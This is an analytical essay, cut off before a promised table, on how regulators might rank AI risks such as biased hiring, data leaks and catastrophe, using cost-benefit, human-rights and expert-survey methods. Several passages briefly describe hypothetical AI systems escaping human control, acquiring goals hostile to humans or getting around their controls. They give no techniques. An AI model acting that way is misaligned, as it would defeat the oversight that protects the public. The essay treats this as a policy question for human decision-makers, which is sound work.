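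Harms without a price tend to count as zero, and a government can also stop putting a price on a harm. According to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in January 2026 to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution, and to consider only the costs to industry. Experts fear this will lead to more pollution and more deaths. An AI regulator could leave a harm out of its calculations without ever deciding to, because companies readily estimate what a fairness audit would cost them, and hardly anyone estimates what fairness is worth.

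The method is also less reliable for catastrophes, because the value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals, and applying it to a million deaths at once is a large extrapolation. Multiplying the standard figure by a million gives $14.2 trillion, but this treats a million deaths in one disaster as equal to a million deaths spread over many years of road accidents, even though only the disaster could bring down a government or a health service. An analyst who uses the standard figure will probably underestimate the harm of a catastrophe as well as the loss of dignity.

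### Scores and weights

Officials who don't want to put a price on every harm can score each risk on several criteria, such as the number of people harmed and how badly each one suffers. They give each criterion a weight, multiply each score by its weight, and add up the results for each risk. Then they change the weights to see whether the ranking changes. The method can include harms that have no market price, and it makes the value judgements visible, so a parliamentary committee or a campaign group can challenge them.

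However, adding a risk to the list can reverse the order of two others. Suppose a regulator scores two risks from 0 to 100 on two equally weighted criteria, the number of people harmed and how badly each suffers. The first risk harms a million people and scores 20 for severity. The second harms half a million and scores 50. If a million people harmed counts as 100 points, the first risk averages 60 points and the second 50. Then the regulator adds a third risk that harms 100 million people and resets the top of the scale to that number. The first risk now gets one point for numbers and the second gets half a point. Their averages fall to 10.5 and about 25, so the second risk ranks above the first although neither has changed. Officials can prevent this by fixing the scale in advance and stating each weight as a trade-off, such as how many more people harmed would offset a given drop in how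 badly each one suffers.

Another common mistake is to add likelihood to the other criteria instead of multiplying the harm by it. Adding gives a fairly high total both to a trivial harm that is certain and to a severe harm that cannot happen.

A single weight is enough for the three invented risks. Suppose the regulator gives more weight to a dollar of harm from violating a right, such as privacy or equal treatment, than to a dollar of other harm. The table shows the weighted expected losses in billions of dollars.

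| Weight on rights harms | Biased hiring | Data leak | Catastrophe | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | Catastrophe, hiring, leak |
| 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 10 | Hiring, catastrophe, leak |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 10 | Hiring, leak, catastrophe |

Biased hiring outranks the catastrophe once the weight exceeds 10, and the leak does once it exceeds 20. Someone who ranks the leak above the catastrophe has to believe either that a dollar of lost privacy matters more than twenty times as much as a dollar of other losses or that one of the other numbers is wrong. A number could be wrong because it is incomplete. If the $1 billion for biased hiring covers only wages, a high weight may be making up for harms the estimate left out, such as humiliation. Adding those harms to the estimate would be more honest than raising the weight. It would also be safer, because a later analyst might add them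 without lowering the weight and so count them twice.

The table also assumes that the catastrophe violates no rights. If it kills people, it violates their right to life, and a regulator that gives all three risks the same weight gets the original order back.

### Ranking by scale, scope and reversibility

Human rights bodies have a method for comparing harms without converting them into money. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are addressed mainly to states and companies. They were not written for ranking national AI risks, but a regulator can borrow their criteria. Under the text in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, companies that cannot deal with all their effects on human rights at once should begin with the most severe, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The commentary in Shift's *UN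 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* says that severity depends on scale, scope and "irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people suffer it. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to their earlier position or an equivalent one.

The method treats compensation differently from cost-benefit analysis. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official guide to the principles, counts money as a remedy only insofar as it can restore the victims in this way. Cost-benefit analysis also allows a company to offset a violation by doing good elsewhere, but the commentary that Shift reproduces rules this out.

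The UN guide also makes severity the main factor in a human rights risk, though probability may help set the order in some circumstances. If the invented catastrophe would kill hundreds of thousands of people, it comes first on scale, scope and irreversibility, and its low probability does little to move it down. People who associate human rights with present harms might not expect that result. The leak probably comes second, because nobody can make a published medical file secret again. Biased hiring comes last, since employers can reopen applications and pay lost wages, although that is little help to someone who has since left the profession.

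A different rights-first rule reverses the order. A government could first address every violation of a protected right that has at least a 50% chance of happening, starting with the most likely, and then rank the remaining risks by expected loss. Biased hiring would then come first, the leak second and the catastrophe third.

The two rules differ on whether a small chance of killing many people wrongs anyone today. The argument for the second rule is that a woman whom a program rejected because of her sex has a legal claim now, and it is hard to justify to her spending the money for investigating her case on preventing an event with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. The argument for the first is that the people who would die in the catastrophe have rights too, even though nobody can name them in advance. Both arguments seem sound, which is a reason for a government to say which rule it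 follows instead of saying only that it puts rights first. The first rule also needs a limit on how improbable a harm may be, or the most frightening scenario anyone can describe would always take priority.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has adapted these criteria to AI. Its method, HUDERIA, is voluntary guidance for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and supporting materials a year later, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*. In an assessment, a team analyses the system and its context, consults the people it may harm, assesses the harms in detail, and plans how to prevent or repair them.

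Under the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the team examines each possible harm for scale, scope, reversibility and probability. These terms are defined more carefully than in most risk matrices. Scope includes how long the harm lasts, and the team also considers what share of a particular group suffers it. Suppose a program wrongly stops the benefits of 5,000 people in a city of a million. They are 0.5 per cent of the city, but if they all belong to a minority of 10,000, they are half of that group. Considering the group's share partly answers Kaminski's complaint that risk analysis works with an average person. Reversibility also depends on the victim, because someone without savings may lose her home over a wrongly stopped payment that a person with savings can wait out.

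The Council of Europe lets the authorities or the project team decide how to combine HUDERIA's four variables, and it lists formulas, risk matrices and rules as options. It advises them to consider harms that are grave for a few people as well as those that are mild for many. This flexibility suits an organisation whose members have different laws, but two teams could follow the guidance faithfully and rank the same harms in opposite orders. A team that chose a matrix would also be subject to the errors Cox described.

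The method was designed to assess one system at a time, and for a single system it can sometimes make ranking unnecessary. Early on, the team considers whether anyone should build or use the system at all. If its use is incompatible with human rights, the work stops, however large the benefits. A regulator with a list of such uses can ban them first and rank only the rest.

### The EPA's separate rankings

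In 1986 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, tried to find out whether his agency was working on the right problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, he asked 75 EPA professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. They examined four kinds of harm: cancer, other diseases, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as poor visibility or acid rain damage to statues. They ranked the problems separately for each kind and did not merge the results into one list. Their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), includes a separate volume for the cancer work group.

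Separate lists let officials set some priorities without deciding how much cancer matters relative to forests. If one problem ranks above another on every list, it deserves priority however the two harms are weighted. RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, reported which problems ranked high on three of the four lists, and those are the natural place to start. Officials need weights only where the lists disagree, and they can then see which harms they are trading off.

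The professionals concluded that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the estimated risks. They rated indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites as a relatively low one, while opinion polls showed the reverse. According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, the public was also highly concerned about accidents at chemical plants and only moderately concerned about pesticides and contaminated drinking water. The public was not necessarily wrong. A problem can rank low because an agency already spends heavily on controlling it, and people may object to a waste dump partly because a company imposed it on them, which a count of cancer cases would not measure.

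The EPA knew the ranking but was not free to follow it. The GAO, Congress's audit office, attributed part of the mismatch to the dozen or so environmental statutes that give the agency its powers. Each statute had its own philosophy and standards, so the EPA had little flexibility to set priorities across all environmental problems. An AI regulator could similarly rank biased hiring as the top risk but have a statute that covers only product safety.

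The exercise was still influential. Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review it and to compare environmental risks again using newer data, which the board did in the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990). The approach became known as comparative risk analysis, and enough projects followed to fill a review of their health rankings alone, Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*.

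Park proposes an even stronger separation for AI, in which each type of system has its own regulatory objectives, measured by international technical standards. Systems that act autonomously, such as self-driving cars, would have to be safe. Systems that allocate jobs or loans would have to be fair and explainable, and those that generate text or images would have to limit misuse and infringement. This is a workable way to write rules, because engineers can measure a car's crash rate and a lender's error rates for different groups without comparing the two. It helps less with dividing a budget, because someone must still decide how many inspectors to assign to cars and how many to lenders. General-purpose models are also hard to fit into the scheme, because the same model may screen job applicants and write software.

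### The severity scale in the 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, put every kind of harm on one scale for a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be. The scale has five levels and covers ten areas of harm, and the team adapted it from earlier frameworks for classifying AI harm. The table shows four of the areas in shortened form.

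| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
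| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Larger breaches, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Putting two harms on the same level treats them as roughly equal, so the scale implies exchange rates. The top level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The Transportation Department's figure of $14.2 million per death is 142 times as high. At that rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to $14.2 trillion, and $100 billion to about 7,000 deaths.

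The implied price of a death also changes from level to level. If the casualties at level 3 are deaths, each is priced at about $1 million. The price drops to $10,000 at the top of level 4, where a million deaths are ranked with a $10 billion loss. The price of privacy falls too, from $1,000 per person at the top of level 2 to $100 at the top of level 3. Some other pairings are stranger. Election interference is on the same level as a loss of between $10,000 and $1 million, and an authoritarian takeover is on the same level as a loss that a large company could survive.

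Saeri and colleagues did not intend these as prices, and they warn that the harms at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because six people who tested the survey found the original figure too low, as some risks already cause more harm than that every year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. The top level has no upper limit, so the rate of $100,000 applies only at its lower edge.

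Even so, the mismatch affects a ranking, because a risk that mainly costs money reaches the top level after doing far less damage, by the American government's valuation, than a risk that mainly kills. An expert who thinks of money when judging fraud and of deaths when judging weapons will therefore make fraud look worse by comparison. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. The American figure reflects what people in a rich country will pay for safety, and a figure from a poorer country would be lower. But a regulator would struggle to defend valuing a life less because the victim was poor.

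Averaging the levels creates a further distortion. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm and a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5 both average 3. Yet the first costs at most $100 million, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion, at least 500 times as much. The study's averages hide such differences, although Saeri and colleagues also report the probability of the top level separately, which is more useful for anyone worried about catastrophe.

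The experts rated lack of transparency as a risk, but because transparency is not one of the ten areas, they could score it only by the deaths, losses or violations it might lead to. When a program turns a person down without explaining why, the scale counts this as harm only if she also loses money or suffers discrimination. The scale also omits harm to animals and to AI systems.

Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to reach a consensus on the scale. That would help with factual questions, such as how many people a nationwide power cut would kill. It is less clear why AI experts should decide how many deaths are as bad as the end of democracy in a country, which is a question for voters and their representatives. A regulator that wants to use the scale could publish the amounts of different harms it treats as equally bad and ask a parliament to correct them, starting with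 the $100,000 figure.

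## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe against frequent smaller harms

In the example, the catastrophe has a larger expected loss than biased hiring because its probability is 0.1 per cent. Nobody could look up that number for a real catastrophe, but a regulator can still work out how low it would have to be to change the order. Biased hiring does $1 billion of harm and the catastrophe would do $10 trillion, so their expected losses are equal when the catastrophe's probability is $1 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe outranks biased hiring only if its probability is higher than this break-even probability. For the data leak, which has an expected loss of $0.5 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 20,000.

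Officials can disagree about the chance of catastrophe and still rank the risks in the same order. An official who puts it at 3 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent will both rank catastrophe first, because both figures are well above the break-even point of 1 in 10,000. But the break-even point rises with the estimate of present harm. If counting humiliation and abandoned careers brought the harm from biased hiring to $5 billion, the catastrophe would need a probability above 1 in 2,000 to outrank it.

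### The case for putting safety first

People who put safety first usually start with the size of the possible harm. Price writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms treat many people as possible heart attack patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack can be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. A false alarm about AI would waste money and delay useful products, but ignoring a real danger could lead to millions of deaths. Price concludes that those who want to set the risk aside carry the heavier burden of proof.

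Taken literally, this rule would let anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster claim the whole budget, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts this but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that some of the field's leading scientists are warning of one. His reply works only if their estimates are at least somewhat reliable. Even then, a risk can be likely enough to take seriously without belonging at the top of a ranking. Similarly, emergency room doctors give a patient with chest pain a quick test, but surgeons operate only if the test finds a problem.

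A separate argument is that nobody could correct a mistake that ended in human extinction, whereas a regulator that wrongly ignores hiring software this year can start auditing it next year, after one more year of harm. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that even indirect ways of gathering evidence about extinction risk typically require building powerful AI, which would increase the risk if it exists. Trial and error, which engineers used to make most machines safe, is therefore a dangerous way to learn whether the risk is real.

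The strongest reply is that failures will be small and recoverable at first. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, expects progress to be gradual and countermeasures to keep pace, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that there is no second chance with existential risks. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared the two men's arguments. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but they disagreed about how fast its capabilities would grow and whether people could recover from failures.

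Across all the interviews, disputes over existential risk likewise came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from different values. Podcast guests are not a sample of regulators, but the result is encouraging because evidence can change a forecast more easily than a value. Data on how quickly companies detect and contain a model that gets around its controls would be useful, but it would support LeCun's view only if the early failures resembled the later, more dangerous ones.

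Advocates also argue that markets neglect catastrophic risk. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) attributes this to the pressure on AI companies to outpace their competitors and to the fact that they are unlikely to pay for the harm their systems do to society at large. He adds that lawmakers also tend to overlook rare disasters. According to the news site TheWrap, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people at the company understood the stakes but were racing to get there first because they believed no one else would act responsibly. If he is right, further warnings to the companies will achieve little, but a rule that binds all of them could remove the reason to race.

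But markets neglect bias too. An employer that buys a biased hiring program doesn't cover the lost wages of the people it wrongly rejects. Kolt's argument therefore supports regulating both risks, and it favours safety only to the extent that catastrophic risk gets less attention from everyone else. He wrote that well-documented harms had received significant resources and larger societal risks far fewer. A regulator would need to check whether this is still true in its own country before relying on it.

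### The case for putting present harms first

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that because policymakers and researchers have limited resources, they should devote most of their time to more urgent risks than extinction. It relies on a forecast that companies were not close to building a system that could threaten humanity, citing "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research, so this part of the argument is out of date.

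The certainty of present harms is a better reason to put them first, partly because it lets a regulator learn from its own work. It can audit hiring programs one year and count the unfair rejections again the next, whereas a year without a catastrophe doesn't show whether a safety programme achieved anything. However, a regulator can be certain of a harm without being certain that its remedy will work, and an audit may change nothing if employers ignore it. Officials can also measure some results of safety programmes, such as how long a laboratory takes to shut down a model or how often testers can get the model to help with a weapon.

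Present harms also have identifiable victims, each of whom may lose a great deal. In the example, 50,000 rejected applicants lost $20,000 each. If the catastrophe had a 0.1 per cent probability and would kill a million of the world's eight billion people at random, each person would have a 1 in 8 million chance of dying in it next year. That risk is worth about $1.80 at the US Transportation Department's value of a statistical life. Biased hiring therefore comes first for someone who gives priority to the individual with the strongest complaint, because $20,000 is more than ten thousand times $1.80. Adding up everyone's complaints puts the catastrophe first, because eight billion people at $1.80 each comes to about $14 billion, compared with $1 billion for the applicants.

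Comparing individuals' complaints explains why many people feel that a government should help those it can see suffering. But it also counts against vaccination campaigns and fire regulations, which protect many people from a small risk each. And if the catastrophe happened, each person it killed would have a far stronger complaint than a rejected applicant.

Adding up the harms from bias also misses how unfairly they are distributed. The same woman may face a biased program when she applies for a job, a loan and a flat, and the third refusal probably hurts her more than the first. A regulator that cares about equality has good reason to give her losses extra weight. The same reasoning adds weight to catastrophes, though, because people with savings and somewhere else to go will get through a long power cut or an epidemic more easily than people without.

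The argument from rights is that a government should stop the violations already under way before it spends money on possible future ones. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, respond by appealing to the right to life. Under human rights law, a state must refrain from killing and must also take adequate measures to prevent deaths. This duty to prevent deaths covers dangers that private companies create. It also covers dangers that no human causes, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to a natural disaster. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states already have a duty to reduce the threat of extinction from AI, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. But a government can't work out from this duty how to divide its money between protecting life and protecting equal treatment.

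### Probabilities that nobody can check

The most serious objection to putting safety first is that the chance of catastrophe can't be estimated reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, examine three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. The second is to use theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics, but no comparable theory describes how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In one long forecasting tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the specialist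 forecasters.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. A forecaster who says 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record. They conclude, partly on political grounds, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

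Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes a similar case in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). He was responding to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Castro objects that extinction requires a long chain of events. AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources. People would have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would then have to overcome every remaining obstacle. He wants governments to invest in risks that researchers can measure, such as fraud and cyberattacks, though he also supports research on containing and monitoring AI.

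An outcome that depends on a long chain of steps can still have a substantial probability. If each of Castro's five steps had an even chance of following the one before, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3 per cent. If each step had about a 16 per cent chance, the probability would fall to the break-even level of 1 in 10,000. Castro is also disputing the risk of extinction, whereas a catastrophe costing $10 trillion could come from people misusing AI, which doesn't require a system with hostile goals.

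Price replies that decision-makers without reliable probabilities often have to use rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned about the *Challenger*, for example, had no large trials to draw on. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as if the probability were very low or no programme could reduce it, and it should be able to defend one of those beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that inaction and coercion are different, because only coercion takes away people's freedom. That seems right for their example of a ban on releasing models, but it is less persuasive for a budget, because taxpayers have already paid and the money will be spent on something.

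Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem, because the higher ones almost entirely determine the result. If half of a regulator's advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the other half put it at 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 200. The regulator could instead look for measures that are worthwhile under both estimates, such as securing hospital computers that criminals already attack.

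### What the same money would buy

Even if everyone accepted the probability of 0.1 per cent, the largest risk might not be the best place to spend money, as the comparison with hiring audits showed. Suppose a regulator can afford one of three measures. It could halve the harm from biased hiring, cut the chance of the leak by 40 per cent, or cut the chance of the catastrophe by 1 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.099 per cent. The hiring measure would prevent $500 million of expected harm, the leak measure $200 million and the safety measure $100 million. The safety measure would therefore rank last, even though the catastrophe is the largest of the three risks.

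Cutting the probability of catastrophe by 5 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.095 per cent, would match the hiring measure. The table shows how the necessary cut changes with the starting probability.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected loss | Cut needed to prevent $500 million of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 0.5 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | 5 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 50 per cent |
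| 1 in 20,000 | $0.5 billion | 100 per cent |

If the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 20,000, even a programme that removed the danger completely would prevent less harm than the hiring measure. If it is 1 in 100, the programme could match the hiring measure with a barely noticeable reduction in the risk. But nobody can observe a fall in probability from 0.1 to 0.095 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on two estimates, the probability of the catastrophe and the programme's effect on it, and the second is at least as hard to check as the first.

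In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would pay at least 10 per cent of the world's consumption every year to avoid extinction, even with LeCun's low estimate of the probability. The paper compares this with the roughly $50 million that people spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, and calls the underinvestment colossal. But the 10 per cent is what it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk, assuming a solution can be bought, so it isn't evidence of what another $50 million would achieve.

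The best choice also depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the regulator can buy each measure repeatedly, and each purchase removes the same share of the remaining harm. A second hiring measure would then prevent $250 million of harm and a third $125 million, while each additional safety measure would prevent only 1 per cent less than the one before. If the regulator always buys the measure that prevents the most harm, its first five purchases are hiring and leak measures. The sixth is the safety measure, as are more than thirty after it. On these invented numbers, a regulator with a small budget should concentrate on present harms, while one with a large budget should spend most of it on safety. Real safety projects may run into diminishing returns sooner, but ranking measures by how much harm the first purchase prevents is a bad guide to spending the whole budget.

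### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody knows the probability of harm. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now extends to public health and dangerous technologies, although they acknowledge that some scholars would confine it to the environment. They quote Vanuatu's ambassador, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

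People also disagree about how much the principle demands. Its weakest form permits governments to regulate an uncertain risk, while a stronger form requires them to. Druzin and colleagues go further and would make AI developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. A 1992 treaty on the North-East Atlantic provides a precedent. It required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that the dumping would do no harm. But Druzin and colleagues accept that shifting the burden of proof still lacks enough international support. Requiring such proof could also amount to a ban on the most capable models, because nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe.

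The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option, including inaction, carries some risk and the principle therefore forbids them all. Delaying a model might prevent an accident but also delay a cancer drug. Another legal scholar, John McGinnis, argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity, and that regulation aimed at the threat should wait until regulators know more.

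Druzin and colleagues note that Sunstein himself makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" allows a large margin of safety for these risks if regulators choose the least costly means. This avoids paralysis when only one option could end in catastrophe, but it doesn't help regulators choose if slowing AI down could also be catastrophic. Castro, for instance, thinks more capable AI would give researchers better tools for cyber defence and for testing safeguards.

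Precaution also doesn't settle the ranking, because some present harms are irreversible too, such as the publication of someone's medical file. It works best as an argument for low-burden rules that gather evidence, which also ease the evidence dilemma. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of requiring developers to register a system with the government if building it takes more than a certain amount of money or computing power.

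### Tolerable levels of risk

A regulator can set a maximum level for each risk and act whenever a company exceeds it, instead of comparing risks with one another. Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He regards this as a crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten the human species. The hypothetical catastrophe's 1 in 1,000 chance is 10,000 times that limit.

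The comparison doesn't specify what the 1 in 10 million should apply to. Airlines achieve it for each flight, but there are so many flights that accidents still happen every year. A regulator would have to decide whether the limit for AI applies to each model, each year or the technology as a whole. If it allowed 1 in 10 million for each new model and companies released a thousand models a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 10,000, the same as the break-even probability. The limit also doesn't account for the number of people at risk. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone on a plane carrying 200 people means 0.00002 expected deaths, while the same chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth means 800.

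A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a company has met it. Regulators would need to see about 30 million flights without a serious accident to be 95 per cent confident that the true accident rate is below 1 in 10 million. Airlines complete that many flights in less than a year, but no one can run 30 million trials of a technology whose failure might kill everyone.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a more detailed version called a risk budget, which sets an acceptable level of expected harm for each component of an AI system. This would show a company which component to fix, but the total risk from many systems could still grow while each stayed within its budget. The idea of a tolerable level is also awkward in principle for discrimination, because a person whom an employer illegally rejects has the same claim however many other victims there are.

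### Harms in the distant future

Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than an equal loss today, a practice called discounting. They do this mainly because money invested now will grow, so a smaller sum today can pay for a larger loss later, and because future people will probably be richer and miss each dollar less. Some economists also give less weight to a harm simply because it comes later.

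Discounting makes no difference to the three risks in the example, because they all concern next year. But *The Economics of p(doom)* also considers a catastrophe that might arrive after 50 years because people had lost the ability to correct the AI. If the $10 trillion loss came that late, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year would reduce its expected value from $10 billion to about $2.3 billion. At 7 per cent it would be about $0.34 billion, less than the expected loss from the data leak. The catastrophe ranks below biased hiring at rates above about 4.7 per cent, so an official could reverse their order by choosing a different standard rate.

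Discounting the harm from a catastrophe is questionable for two reasons. It assumes the economy will keep growing, which a large enough catastrophe would prevent, and it treats lives like money. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 370 deaths in 200 years' time, and it is hard to justify giving people less weight because they are born later. Without any discounting, however, the combined interests of all future generations would outweigh almost anything a regulator could do for people now. A defensible compromise is to discount monetary costs and benefits, count deaths separately and show how the ranking changes with the discount rate.

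### When smaller harms add up to a catastrophe

All these methods treat the catastrophe and the present harms as separate risks, as do many people in the debate. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on biased AI, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) challenges this division. People usually picture a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe could also be accumulative, with many smaller harms gradually weakening a society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

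Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would end civilisation on its own, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. Governments cannot restore order because people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

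Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example only partly supports her, since the pandemic also showed that societies can recover from a global shock. The second objection is that so many interacting causes are impossible to track or predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a simpler explanation, but it does not make the hypothesis easier to test. She acknowledges that researchers still need new methods for estimating how small risks combine.

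If she is right, the ranking of present harms has to change. Suppose biased hiring reduced trust in institutions and so raised the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. That increase would add $1 billion to the expected harm from biased hiring, as much as all the lost wages. Nobody can measure a change that small, so advocates of almost any cause could claim that the harm they oppose has the same effect. Kasirzadeh does not think that every social harm could contribute to a catastrophe. A regulator could narrow the list by asking which harms would make it harder to recover from a large shock. Insecure hospital networks and fake emergency announcements are strong candidates, and biased hiring is probably a weaker one.

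Kasirzadeh recommends addressing decisive catastrophes through central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative catastrophes, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. A privacy regulator in such a network would be doing safety work whenever it reported that the same security flaw had appeared in banks, hospitals and power companies.

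## Asking experts for a ranking

A regulator that cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe, or agree on a price for lost privacy, can ask specialists for their judgement. In a Delphi study, a structured way to do this, experts answer the same questions in several rounds without meeting. After each round they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity gives them less reason to defer to a famous colleague. Reading each other's reasons also clears up disagreements that arose only because they understood a definition differently.

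### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds online in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had worked for at least two years in a relevant job or made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design but had no influence on the results.

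The panel included staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms, according to *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. More than two-thirds of those who named their employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Only 12 worked in government and nine at leading AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America and two were from Africa.

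For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels of the severity scale, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, catastrophe, begins at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparable. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the level of the most severe one. A biased system that harms people's finances, health and legal rights therefore scores no higher than one that causes only the worst of those three harms.

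The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

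The main ranking uses mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which the experts put 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of their points on levels 1 to 5 respectively. Multiplying each share by its level and adding the results gives a mean severity of 2.55.

### The five most severe risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the number of people who claimed expertise in each.

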